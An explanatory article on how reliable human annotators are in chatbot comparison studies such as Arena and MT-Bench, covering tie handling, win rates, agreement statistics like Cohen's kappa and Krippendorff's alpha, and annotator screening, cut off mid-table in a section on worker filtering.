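# How reliable are human annotators in chatbot comparison studies? Pay, time per item and majority voting

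## What happens in a chatbot comparison study

A chatbot comparison study measures which chatbots people prefer. Participants read two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and choose the better answer. Researchers add up the choices to rank the chatbots. They also use the individual choices to check whether a computer program could make the choices instead.

Comparison studies fill a gap left by exam-style tests. A program can mark a multiple-choice question against an answer key, but a request for a poem or advice has no key. Matching the chatbot's words against a reference answer doesn't help much either. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for a weekend activity. If the reference answer is about sport and the chatbot recommends dinner with friends, the suggestion may be fine even though the two answers share almost no words.

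So researchers turn to human readers, and usually ask them to compare answers rather than score them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Chatbot Arena* that a large crowd of strangers will not apply a marking scale in the same way, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they like better. But comparisons don't measure how good an answer is on an absolute scale. Zhang and colleagues had people rate single answers from 1 to 5 because a chatbot can lead a preference ranking without anyone learning how often it invents facts.

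Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known study of this kind. It runs continuously on a public website where visitors compare chatbots. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses Arena's ranking and that the company's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue.

### One item from start to finish

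In an invented example, two chatbots receive the prompt "My landlord wants to raise the rent by 8 percent. Write an email asking for a smaller increase." One returns four plain sentences, and the other returns three paragraphs with a list of arguments and a counter-offer. The prompt and the two answers together make one comparison item. An annotator is anyone, paid or unpaid, who reads the item and chooses between the answers.

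The source of the prompts varies by study. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses 80 handwritten questions in eight categories, from writing to math, each with a follow-up. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses 805 instructions from five public collections. On Arena, the visitor types the prompt. Some items are much longer than the rent email. Annotators for *G-Long* (2026), a project on chatbots with long-term memory, had to read an entire dialogue history before choosing.

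The researchers hide the chatbots' names because a reader who recognizes a famous product may judge the product instead of the answer. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count toward the ranking. An answer can also reveal which chatbot wrote it by mentioning its maker, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or a company.

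The researchers also shuffle the order of the answers. People and language models can both favor an answer because of its position on the screen, so if one chatbot's answers were always on the left, this bias would be mistaken for a difference in quality. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) randomized the order for each item, and its guidelines warned annotators not to assume that "A" meant the same system from one row to the next. *DARC* (2026) also drew a new order for each annotator, which affects how much annotators seem to agree. If everyone sees the same answer first, the bias pushes them toward the same choice, and they seem to agree more than they would on content alone. If each annotator gets a fresh order, the bias can push them toward different choices. Shuffling spreads the bias over both chatbots but does not remove it from any single choice.

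Annotators then receive instructions, which vary a good deal between studies. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to act as impartial judges, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore length. Dubois and colleagues listed things to consider, including aesthetics, then told annotators to follow their own judgment and preference. Arena's *How It Works* asks visitors which answer "best fits your needs". By contrast, the annotators for *PADMÉ* (2026) had to judge conversations on one named criterion only, even when the conversation that was better on that criterion had failed at its task.

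What counts as an error depends on these differences. A reader who finds the long rent email pushy and picks the short one has followed Arena's instructions. If the instructions had been to judge only how many arguments each email contains, the same choice would be an error.

Studies also differ in the choices they give annotators. G-Long's annotators had only two buttons and had to pick a winner. Other studies let annotators decline to pick one but discourage it. In *PATS* (2026), a comparison of AI tutors, annotators could choose "No preference" only if they could not decide. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators to use the tie button sparingly and let each of them skip up to five questions. Dubois and colleagues offered no tie. They gave each side a "better" and a "slightly better" button, told annotators to use the weaker one for pairs that were nearly the same, and later merged the two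 grades when they trained models on the data. An evaluation tool from NVIDIA offers strong and ordinary preferences for each side, a tie, "both bad" and a skip. Arena, as Chiang and colleagues described it, also kept "tie" apart from "both are bad". That seems sensible, because two good answers and two useless ones are very different outcomes even though neither produces a winner.

The choice that one annotator records on one item is a label: first answer, second answer or, where the study allows it, a tie.

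One label is weak evidence about a chatbot, so researchers run the same two chatbots on many prompts and compute a win rate, the share of items on which annotators prefer one chatbot's answer to the other's. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. If 200 items with one label each give 90 labels for the first chatbot, 70 for the second and 40 ties, the first chatbot's win rate is 45% when ties are included in the total and about 56% when they are excluded.

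| Treatment of the 40 ties | First chatbot's win rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90 of 160, or 56% |
| Count each as half a win | 110 of 200, or 55% |
| Count them as items it did not win | 90 of 200, or 45% |

The labels are the same in every row, but the last row looks like a defeat. *EmoStance* (2026), a study of empathetic replies, left out both kinds of neutral label, "both good" and "both bad". Counting a tie as half a win is a convention from chess, and it treats a tie as a sign that the two players are equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, dispute that reading for chatbots. If a prompt is easy enough, nearly any chatbot will answer it well, and a tie then shows only that the prompt was easy.

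### Who supplies the labels

Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Researchers usually screen them first. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 candidates a test of 25 items on which most of the project's five student authors had agreed, and kept the 16 whose choices matched the authors' more than 70 percent of the time. Screening can also continue during the work. For PATS, the researchers mixed in a few control pairs in which one conversation was plainly better, to catch people who were not reading. *DARC* used similar checks, along with items that told the annotator which button to press.

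Some studies hire experts instead, though "expert" has no fixed meaning. The 58 "expert-level" annotators of Zheng and colleagues were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than the average crowdworker. PATS is a borderline case because its 120 annotators came from Prolific, but all of them were teachers comparing lessons. An expert can recognize that a confidently worded answer is false, which matters a lot for a question about tax law and hardly at all for a birthday poem.

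Some comparisons use votes from unpaid visitors to a public site. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues described Chatbot Arena as a free site that anyone could use without registering, and by January 2024 Chiang and colleagues had counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Visitors don't have to pass a qualification test before voting, although Chiang and colleagues proposed a statistical test to flag users whose votes departed from the usual pattern. One advantage visitors have over hired annotators is that the person who typed the rent prompt may really have a landlord and know what kind of email would help, whereas a crowdworker has to guess.

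Because visitors write their own prompts, however, nearly every prompt is new, and an item ordinarily gets only one label, from the visitor who wrote the prompt. A paid study can send the same item to as many annotators as the budget allows. PATS used at least three for each pair.

### Two uses for the same labels

Researchers first use the labels to rank the chatbots. With two chatbots, the one with the higher win rate ranks first. With more, researchers can compare each one with the same reference chatbot, as Dubois and colleagues did, and rank them by win rate.

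Arena has too many chatbots for that, and they come and go, so it fits a statistical model to all the votes at once. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every chatbot a score. If chatbot *i* has score *sᵢ* and chatbot *j* has score *sⱼ*, then

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*sⱼ* − *sᵢ*)).

A computer looks for the scores that best fit the recorded votes. Two chatbots with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a vote, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring chatbot's chance to about 73 percent. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a chatbot joins the public ranking.

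The other use of labels is to check a substitute for the annotators. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, which of two answers is better. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. Unlike a human annotator, a judge won't remember a pair it has already seen, so researchers can show it the pair again with the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues did this with each pair and recorded a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times. *PersEvalBench* (2026) also ran every pair in both orders and reported how often the choice stayed the same.

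Researchers test the judge by running it on items that people have already labeled and counting how often it matches the human labels. Those labels don't have to be collected as pairwise comparisons. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three reports, and the researchers split each ranking into three pairwise results to compare with automatic scores.

One label per item can be enough to rank chatbots. Labeling mistakes that favor neither chatbot narrow the measured gap between the two but don't reverse it on average, and more items make the estimate steadier. Testing a judge is more demanding because its choices are checked item by item. Suppose the judge prefers the short rent email and the only label favors the long one. The judge may be wrong, or the annotator may have unusual tastes or have clicked the wrong button, and one label isn't enough to tell which.

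With a single human label per item, researchers can measure how often the judge matches a human, but they have no measure of human agreement to compare that figure with. The usual comparison is raw agreement between people, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, which requires at least two labels on the same item. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three annotators who vote A, A and B. A judge that votes A matches two of the three, and no judge could do better on that item. Human disagreement therefore limits how high any judge can score.

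The majority label is the choice that most annotators of an item made, here A. Many researchers treat it as the correct answer. *EmoStance* instead analyzes the individual labels, on the grounds that people can reasonably prefer different replies.

### Why two annotators give different labels

Sometimes an annotator makes a mistake. Suppose a prompt asks how many days lie between March 3 and April 20. One chatbot correctly answers 48, and the other answers 47 with a neat explanation. An annotator who prefers the second answer for its explanation, without counting the days, has chosen the worse answer by a standard they would accept. More time or a better-informed annotator could have prevented the mistake.

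Annotators disagree about the rent email because their tastes differ. One wants four sentences that a busy landlord will read, while another wants the email to include the arguments and the counter-offer. Both have read carefully, and neither would change their mind if a colleague explained the other view. Taking more care will not make them agree, because neither has made a mistake.

Some pairs of answers are too similar to rank. Asked for the capital of Australia, one chatbot might write "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the other "Canberra is the capital of Australia." An annotator without a tie button has to pick one more or less at random, so two annotators will disagree about half the time. Dubois and colleagues found pairs that differed only in punctuation. A tie button prevents much of this disagreement if annotators feel free to use it.

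An item is contested if the whole population of annotators, not just the two or three who saw it, would be close to evenly split on it. Differences of taste and near-identical answers can both produce contested items. An ordinary slip does not, since most careful readers would still choose the same answer. Mistakes can make an item contested, however, when the question is so hard that half its readers choose the wrong answer.

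When two annotators disagree, the data contain one label for the first answer and one for the second, whether the cause was a difference in taste, a random guess or a slip. Showing the same annotators the item again some weeks later would help to separate these causes. An annotator with a settled taste would probably repeat the earlier choice, one who had guessed would switch about half the time, and one who had slipped might well correct the error. With a single round of labels, researchers have to infer the cause from the item itself or from how a larger group of annotators divides.

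## How agreement between annotators is measured

A single round of labels shows how often two annotators disagreed, but not why. Researchers have at least six ways to summarize that count in one figure, and they give very different results on the same labels. In the invented table below, three annotators have labeled ten comparison items. F stands for the first answer, S for the second and T for a tie.

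| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | F | F | F | S | S | F | S | F | T | S |
| Ben | F | F | F | S | S | F | T | S | T | F |
| Cleo | F | F | S | S | S | T | S | F | F | T |

Ada and Ben gave the same label on seven of the ten items, so their raw agreement is 70%. Ada and Cleo matched on six items, and Ben and Cleo on four. Across all three pairs, that makes 17 matches out of 30, or 57%.

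Raw agreement is easy to understand, but some of it comes from chance. Two annotators choosing at random between two options will agree half the time, and with three options a third of the time. Agreement of 57% is therefore poor with two options and rather better with three.

### Correcting for chance

Chance-corrected statistics subtract the agreement that guessing would produce and divide by the most that was left to gain. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

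κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. Ada chose F five times, S four times and T once, while Ben chose F five times, S three times and T twice. If they had each assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.39. Their kappa is (0.70 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.51.

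With three annotators there are three Cohen's kappas, one for each pair, and they can differ a lot. Ada and Cleo score 0.35, but Ben and Cleo score only 0.06. Kappas vary between pairs in real studies too. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, the three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23 when they chose between chatbots. One pair agreed no more often than expected by chance, which can't be seen from the average raw agreement of 57.6%.

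Fleiss' kappa gives one figure for the whole group. The formula is the same, but *pₒ* is the average over all pairs of annotators, and *pₑ* is calculated from the pooled labels. The thirty labels in the table are 14 Fs, 11 Ss and 5 Ts, so *pₑ* = (14/30)² + (11/30)² + (5/30)² = 0.38. Fleiss' kappa is (0.567 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 0.30.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

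The observed disagreement *Dₒ* is 13 pairs out of 30, or 0.433. The expected disagreement *Dₑ* is the probability that two labels drawn from the pool of thirty, without putting the first one back, would differ, which is 0.641. Alpha is therefore 0.32. It differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because the first label is not put back, and the difference shrinks as the number of labels grows.

Researchers often choose alpha because it can handle missing labels and annotators who did unequal amounts of work, which are both normal in crowdsourced data, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) used it because each annotator had rated only some of the questions.

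Alpha can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. The version above treats F against T and F against S as equally bad. An ordinal version places the tie between the two answers, so it penalizes F against T less. On the invented table, it gives 0.45 instead of 0.32. Because the version changes the result, a study that reports "Krippendorff's alpha" without naming the version leaves out an important detail.

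A simpler correction, Randolph's kappa, assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often, regardless of how often the annotators used each one. Chance agreement with *k* options is therefore 1/*k*. Randolph's kappa for the table is (0.567 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.35. *Multilingual Simplification of Medical Texts* (2023) used this measure for its human ratings. Readers can calculate it from a published agreement percentage without seeing the labels.

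### Giving credit for ties, and comparing with a majority

Some researchers count a tie against a win as half a disagreement. *LIMA* (2023), a study of how little training data a chatbot needs, used tie-discounted accuracy. Two annotators earn one point if they give the same label, half a point if exactly one of them chose a tie, and nothing if they chose opposite answers. In the invented table, 17 pairs of labels match, 8 combine a tie with a win, and 5 are opposed. The score is (17 + 8 × ½) / 30 = 0.70, compared with a raw agreement of 0.57.

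The half points also raise the scores of annotators who guess. If two annotators choose at random, each calling a tie with probability *t* and otherwise picking either side equally often, their expected score is ½ + *t*²/2. This is always at least 0.5, and it is 0.56 if they use all three options equally. A tie-discounted accuracy of 0.70 is therefore a smaller improvement over chance than it may seem.

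Another option is to leave out every pair of labels that includes a tie. In the table, this leaves 21 pairs, of which 16 (76%) match. This figure measures only how often two annotators pick the same winner when both pick one.

Leave-one-out agreement is how often an annotator's label matches the majority label of the other annotators on the same item. Researchers set aside each label in turn and compare it with the rest. On item 3, Ada and Ben chose F and Cleo chose S, so Cleo's label doesn't match the majority of the other two. When Ada's label is set aside, Ben and Cleo disagree, so there is no majority to compare it with. Excluding such ties, the labels in the table match in 12 of 17 comparisons, or 71%.

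Studies that use leave-one-out agreement need a rule for items on which the other annotators split. If an annotator who matches one of two divided colleagues gets half credit, the table's figure falls to 57%, the same as the raw agreement. With three annotators, this rule always makes the two measures equal, so leave-one-out agreement adds information only when researchers drop the splits or collect more labels per item.

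Setting the label aside is essential because, if Cleo's own label helps form the majority, that label is partly compared with itself. On the nine items that have a majority, the annotators match it in 22 of 27 cases (81%) when their own labels count toward it.

| Measure, on the same thirty labels | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement, ties counted | 0.57 |
| Raw agreement, ties left out | 0.76 |
| Tie-discounted accuracy | 0.70 |
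| Leave-one-out agreement, splits left out | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa, Ada and Ben only | 0.51 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.30 |
| Kappa with uniform chance | 0.35 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all disagreements equal | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.45 |

### The MT-Bench human study

The best-known agreement figures for chatbot comparisons come from the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced the MT-Bench question set. Six models answered its 80 two-turn questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They ranged widely in ability, from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, to GPT-4, the strongest model of its day, so many pairs of answers must have been easy to judge.

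The 58 annotators each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions. For each question, they saw two unnamed models' answers to the opening prompt and voted, then did the same for the follow-up. For some questions, such as those on math and reasoning, they could look at a reference solution. The study collected about 3,000 votes.

Six models form 15 pairs, and 15 pairs on 80 questions with two turns each make 2,400 possible items, so an item received little more than one vote on average. The agreement figures come from the items that at least two annotators happened to judge.

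Zheng and colleagues published the raw agreement between two randomly chosen annotators both with ties counted as a third option and with ties removed.

| | Raw agreement | Votes compared | Chance-corrected, uniform chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 63% | 721 | about 0.45 |
| First turn, ties removed | 81% | 479 | 0.62 |
| Second turn, ties counted | 67% | 707 | about 0.50 |
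| Second turn, ties removed | 82% | 474 | 0.64 |

The last column is calculated from the chance levels listed in the study, 33% with ties and 50% without. For the first turn, this gives (0.63 − 0.333) / 0.667 ≈ 0.45 with ties and (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.62 without.

Removing ties raises raw agreement by 18 points on the first turn. Part of the rise is due to chance, because annotators are more likely to match by luck with two options than with three, but agreement corrected for chance also rises by about 0.17. This is probably because removing ties drops the third of votes in which an annotator could not separate the answers, leaving an easier set of items.

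Most later mentions of the study cite the 81% figure, which is fair for cases where both annotators picked a winner. The better figure for how often two of the study's annotators gave the same response to an item is 63%.

Zheng and colleagues also voted themselves. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on the first turn with ties and 87% without, but these figures come from only 49 and 31 votes. In a separate comparison, annotators matched the majority 81% of the time with ties and 90% without. The study's definition of the majority does not exclude the annotator's own vote. If that vote was counted, the figures are too high for the same reason Cleo's were, and the effect could be large with so few votes per item.

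### When one answer nearly always wins

Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa can give different scores to annotators who disagree equally often. Suppose two annotators label 100 items without ties and disagree on eight, first in a study where the chatbots are evenly matched and then in one where chatbot X is far better than chatbot Y. Raw agreement is 92% in both studies, but kappa is lower in the second because two annotators who both usually choose X would agree more often by chance.

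| | Both prefer X | Both prefer Y | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even contest | 46 | 46 | 8 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| One-sided contest | 91 | 1 | 8 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |

In the one-sided contest, each annotator prefers X on 95 items, and the eight disagreements are split equally between them. Two people who picked X 95% of the time without reading would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. The annotators agree on 92%, only 1.5 percentage points more, so kappa is close to zero even though they rarely disagree.

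In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". The study also reported the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.853. For two options, PABAK is 2*pₒ* − 1, where *pₒ* is the observed agreement. This is the same as calculating kappa on the assumption that both options are equally likely by chance.

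*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) goes further and omits Cohen's kappa because its validation sets are skewed by design. This removes a misleading figure but also loses some information. Two annotators who clicked "correct" every time without reading would get a perfect PABAK, whereas a low kappa is at least a sign that the labels contain almost no evidence about the rare exceptions, which in the example are the few items that Y may have won. That hardly matters for establishing that X is better, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether a judge can spot Y's wins.

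*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and raw agreement together. This seems the most useful approach, because a reader who sees 92% raw agreement beside an alpha or kappa of 0.16 can tell that most labels fell in one category.

In a comparison study, the skew also depends on how researchers record the labels. If X's answer appears first on half the items, and both annotators see the same order, then "first" and "second" each make up about half the labels, however badly Y loses. Kappa for the one-sided contest is then 0.84. If the researchers record the name of the winning chatbot instead, the same choices give a kappa of 0.16.

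Chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced, so the same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when labels are skewed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 LLM judges with benchmark labels, reports the opposite effect. It found that a raw agreement of 85% on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and it attributes the gap to balanced labels raising chance agreement. With two evenly used labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of about 71%, which arises when one of the two labels accounts for more than 80% of the total.

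### Comparing figures from different studies

Agreement figures for the same labels can look contradictory. *Rating Roulette* (2025) recomputed human agreement on MT-Bench, found an accuracy of 0.827 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.478, and concluded that chance inflates accuracy. But if the labels were balanced between two options, an accuracy of 0.827 would correspond to an alpha of about 0.65, so chance couldn't explain the whole gap. Either one label dominated or the two figures were calculated with ties handled differently. A difference in handling ties would fit the table above, where the corrected values with ties counted are about 0.45 and 0.50.

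*STABLEVAL* (2026) reports only 53.0% pairwise agreement for MT-Bench, and unanimity on 16.6% of items. These items appear to be single answers rather than pairs, since the paper lists 6,710 annotations of 960 responses, and six models answering 80 two-turn questions produce 960 answers. Each vote therefore seems to count twice, once for each answer in the pair. If so, two annotators who compared the same answer with different rivals could count as disagreeing, although neither contradicted the other.

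So 53%, 63%, 81% and 83% all describe how well people agreed in one study. Comparing agreement figures across studies can mislead in more ways, as two further examples show.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, introduced the Tülu family of open chatbots and had 18 researchers and students compare the chatbots' answers. The annotators used a five-point scale that ran from "clearly better" for one answer to "clearly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. Wang and colleagues merged the "clearly" and "slightly" grades, which left three options, and assigned two annotators to each of 119 examples. Agreement between the annotators, measured as tie-discounted accuracy, was 0.72.

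*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) recruited annotators on Prolific to compare 175 pairs of hotel and restaurant booking dialogues. Two people read each pair and chose the system its user would find more satisfying, or said the two were "about the same". Ties made up 22% of ratings. Raw agreement was 47.4% and kappa was 0.189. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 65.1% and kappa to 0.304.

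Comparing 0.72 with 47.4% exaggerates how much more the Tülu annotators agreed, because the 0.72 includes half points for pairs on which only one annotator chose the tie. The percentages published by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues can be converted to the same measure because they fit only one set of counts: both annotators chose the tie on 12 pairs, one did on 54, and neither did on 109. The 83 matches and 54 half points give a tie-discounted accuracy of 0.63.

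| | Raw, ties counted | Raw, ties removed | Tie-discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first turn | 63% | 81% | about 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | 0.72 |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | 47.4% | 65.1% | 0.63 |

The MT-Bench value in the last column is an estimate that treats the 721 and 479 as pairs of labels. On a common scale, the gap between the Tülu and Prolific studies shrinks from 25 points to nine, which is only about two standard errors for samples of this size. *LIMA*'s figures are even less certain because they come from only 50 examples. It found 82% agreement between crowdworkers and 78% between its own authors, a four-point difference that could easily be due to chance.

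Annotators given the same tie option may use it differently. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), which compared human and machine translations, one rater marked no ties in 50 items and another marked 15. These two could have agreed on at most 35 items, or 70%, even if they had the same opinion of every translation and differed only in how large a gap they required before choosing a winner. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a study of AI systems that rebuild scientific figures as slides, 1,280 of 4,270 human labels recorded no decisive preference, and the main agreement measure excludes them.

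Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of items as on the choice of statistic. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.80 among six graduate students comparing answers to coding prompts. To keep the task manageable, the researchers selected shorter comparisons on which at least two LLM judges already agreed. People will probably agree more on such items than on a random sample, so the gap between this 94% and MT-Bench's 63% or 81% isn't evidence of better annotators.

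Some figures measure the correlation between annotators' scores rather than how often annotators choose the same answer. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.967 between nine annotators who scored single answers from 0 to 100. Correlation is high when annotators' scores rise and fall together, even if one always gives 20 points more than another. The answers came from a very small model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and covered subjects such as arithmetic and factual knowledge. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence of how often two people would prefer the same one of two good emails.

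Two agreement figures are comparable only if the studies use the same number of options, the same rule for ties and the same statistic, including its model of chance agreement. Even then, a difference may come from the items or the instructions. For example, the annotators on Prolific had to guess what somebody else would find satisfying, which is arguably harder than saying which answer is better.

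### What "moderate agreement" is worth

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI for dementia caregivers, follows this scale and describes a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among its three raters as "moderate".

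Landis and Koch described their divisions as arbitrary, and the description a set of labels receives also depends on how agreement is calculated. The first-turn labels of MT-Bench show moderate agreement when ties are counted and substantial agreement when they are excluded. In the invented one-sided contest, agreement is "slight" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by PABAK.

The threshold for acceptable agreement also varies between papers. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites a kappa of 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement, but notes in a footnote that the threshold in many texts is 0.80. *Rating Roulette* treats 0.8 as the accepted threshold, and agreement among MT-Bench's annotators is far below that.

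A kappa threshold of 0.8 makes sense when every item has a correct label that a trained person should find. For *LaoBench* (2025), a set of test questions in Lao, three annotators independently marked the correct answer to 500 items and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87. A kappa of 0.5 would have indicated a problem with the questions or the annotators. The choice between a short and a long rent email has no correct label, so a kappa of 0.5 there may mean only that people want different emails.

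Annotators can read closely and still disagree, so a low agreement value does not show that they were careless. In the 2018 translation study, agreement between raters was low, but they missed only 1 of 40 deliberately spoiled items when judging whole documents and 5 of 128 when judging sentences.

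## Why annotators disagree, and what screening them changes

To find out why annotators disagree, researchers have to change either the pair of answers, the people judging them, the form of the question or the date, and hold the other three fixed.

### When two answers are close

When 95% of people would prefer the first of two answers, two people picked at random will agree about 90% of the time. If only 60% would prefer it, they will agree 52% of the time, barely better than tossing coins, even if both read carefully.

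Annotators disagreed in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), where the researchers compared their own Guanaco chatbots with rivals such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair of answers to 80 prompts. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, close to the figure of about 0.45 for MT-Bench's first turn with ties counted. Agreement was lower when both systems were strong, although the paper doesn't give a figure for the drop.

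The researchers who built Guanaco then compared answers from its largest version and ChatGPT themselves, and disagreed with each other about many of them. A lack of skill or interest is unlikely to explain this, since they were specialists judging their own chatbot. They concluded that subjective preference starts to matter a lot when two systems are close in quality.

The crowdworkers' votes also put the largest Guanaco barely ahead of the smallest, which has about a ninth as many parameters. The ratings that Dettmers and colleagues computed from those votes imply that the largest would win about 52% of contests between the two, while ratings based on GPT-4's judgments on the same prompts imply 69%. We can't tell from the kappa whether the small model's answers really were almost as good to a human reader or the workers missed differences that GPT-4 picked up.

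Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, varied the answers much more widely. They work at the freelance marketplace Upwork and hired professional writers to script everyday conversations. At each turn, a language model wrote its own version of the next reply. Five annotators then rated how closely it matched the writer's reply in content and style, and whether it was reasonable. The dataset, UPHELD, has about 30,000 sets of five labels. Average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the cases.

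As a check, the researchers included some random replies and some paraphrases of the writer's own reply. Annotators agreed most on these two kinds, where the right rating was obvious, and less on the replies of every real model. Since the annotation procedure was the same throughout, the difference must come largely from the replies. The annotators rated similarity and reasonableness, not preference, so the results support the point about chatbot comparisons only by analogy.

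Both answers in each pair of AlpacaFarm's training data came from the same model, so they tended to be close in quality. Dubois and colleagues told annotators to use the two "slightly better" buttons as little as possible, but annotators still used them for about 18% of labels. MT-Bench, by contrast, compared GPT-4 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Agreement in a study of two leading chatbots should therefore be lower than in MT-Bench, even with equally good annotators.

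### What AlpacaFarm's entry test selected for

Dubois and colleagues put more effort into recruiting annotators than most researchers do. Their entry test had 25 items, each a pair of answers that OPT 6B, a small open model, had written early in the project. The five student authors labeled a shared set of such pairs and chose test items from those on which a majority of them agreed. The team kept 16 of the 34 Mechanical Turk workers who took the test.

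When five people choose between two answers, one answer always gets a majority. Requiring a majority therefore excludes no items, unless the authors counted "better" and "slightly better" as different labels or required more than a three-to-two majority. An item on which the authors split three to two could have been included in the test, with the preference of three students as its correct answer.

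The test was certainly good at keeping out people who guess. Matching the authors on more than 70% of 25 items means matching at least 18, and someone choosing at random has about a 2% chance of that. But a careful reader can fail too:

| How often the candidate shares the authors' preference | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 80% | 89% |

The test could have selected for accuracy or for the authors' taste, depending on its 25 items. In one worked example from the annotators' guidelines, the instruction is to paraphrase "What is the capital of France?" One answer paraphrases the question and the other says the capital is Paris. Anyone who reads the instruction will choose the first, so a test made of such items measures attention. Since a small early model wrote the test answers, many of them probably failed in such obvious ways. For other items, the guidelines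 told annotators to go by their own aesthetics and preference, so disagreeing with five students at one university on those items isn't an error.

The pass rate can't separate the two explanations, but the 18 rejected candidates' answers might. If they were guessing, they would have agreed with each other about half the time. If they were careful but shared a different taste, they would have tended to choose the same answers on the items where they disagreed with the authors.

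Labels from the main study suggest that the test removed guessers without producing a consensus. Dubois and colleagues compared one annotator's label with the majority of three others and found that they matched 66% of the time, less than the 70% needed to pass the test. However, the test was probably easier, since the authors had chosen items they agreed on themselves.

Screening continued during the work. The researchers compared each annotator's choices with GPT-4's and found one person who matched it only about 50% of the time, far less than the others did. They stopped working with this annotator and deleted their labels. The annotator was most likely guessing, since someone with consistently opposite tastes would have matched GPT-4 less than 50% of the time. However, the project was also testing GPT-4 as a substitute for human annotators. Removing a person for disagreeing with GPT-4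 raises the measured agreement between GPT-4 and people. The effect is small with one annotator, but screening people this way routinely would make the test circular. A few control items with one plainly bad answer would catch the same person without that problem.

AlpacaFarm's human results came from 13 crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues warn that such a small group may not represent people in general, and cite its preference for longer answers as a possible bias. An entry test based on the researchers' own choices can add to this risk, because it favors people who resemble the researchers.

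### From 200 workers to eight

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter filter to find Mechanical Turk workers who would agree with each other on hard rating tasks. The study was about text summaries rather than chatbots. It admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The first task taught the workers six criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article, and then tested them on three summaries that the researchers had already rated.

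| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Took the first task | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
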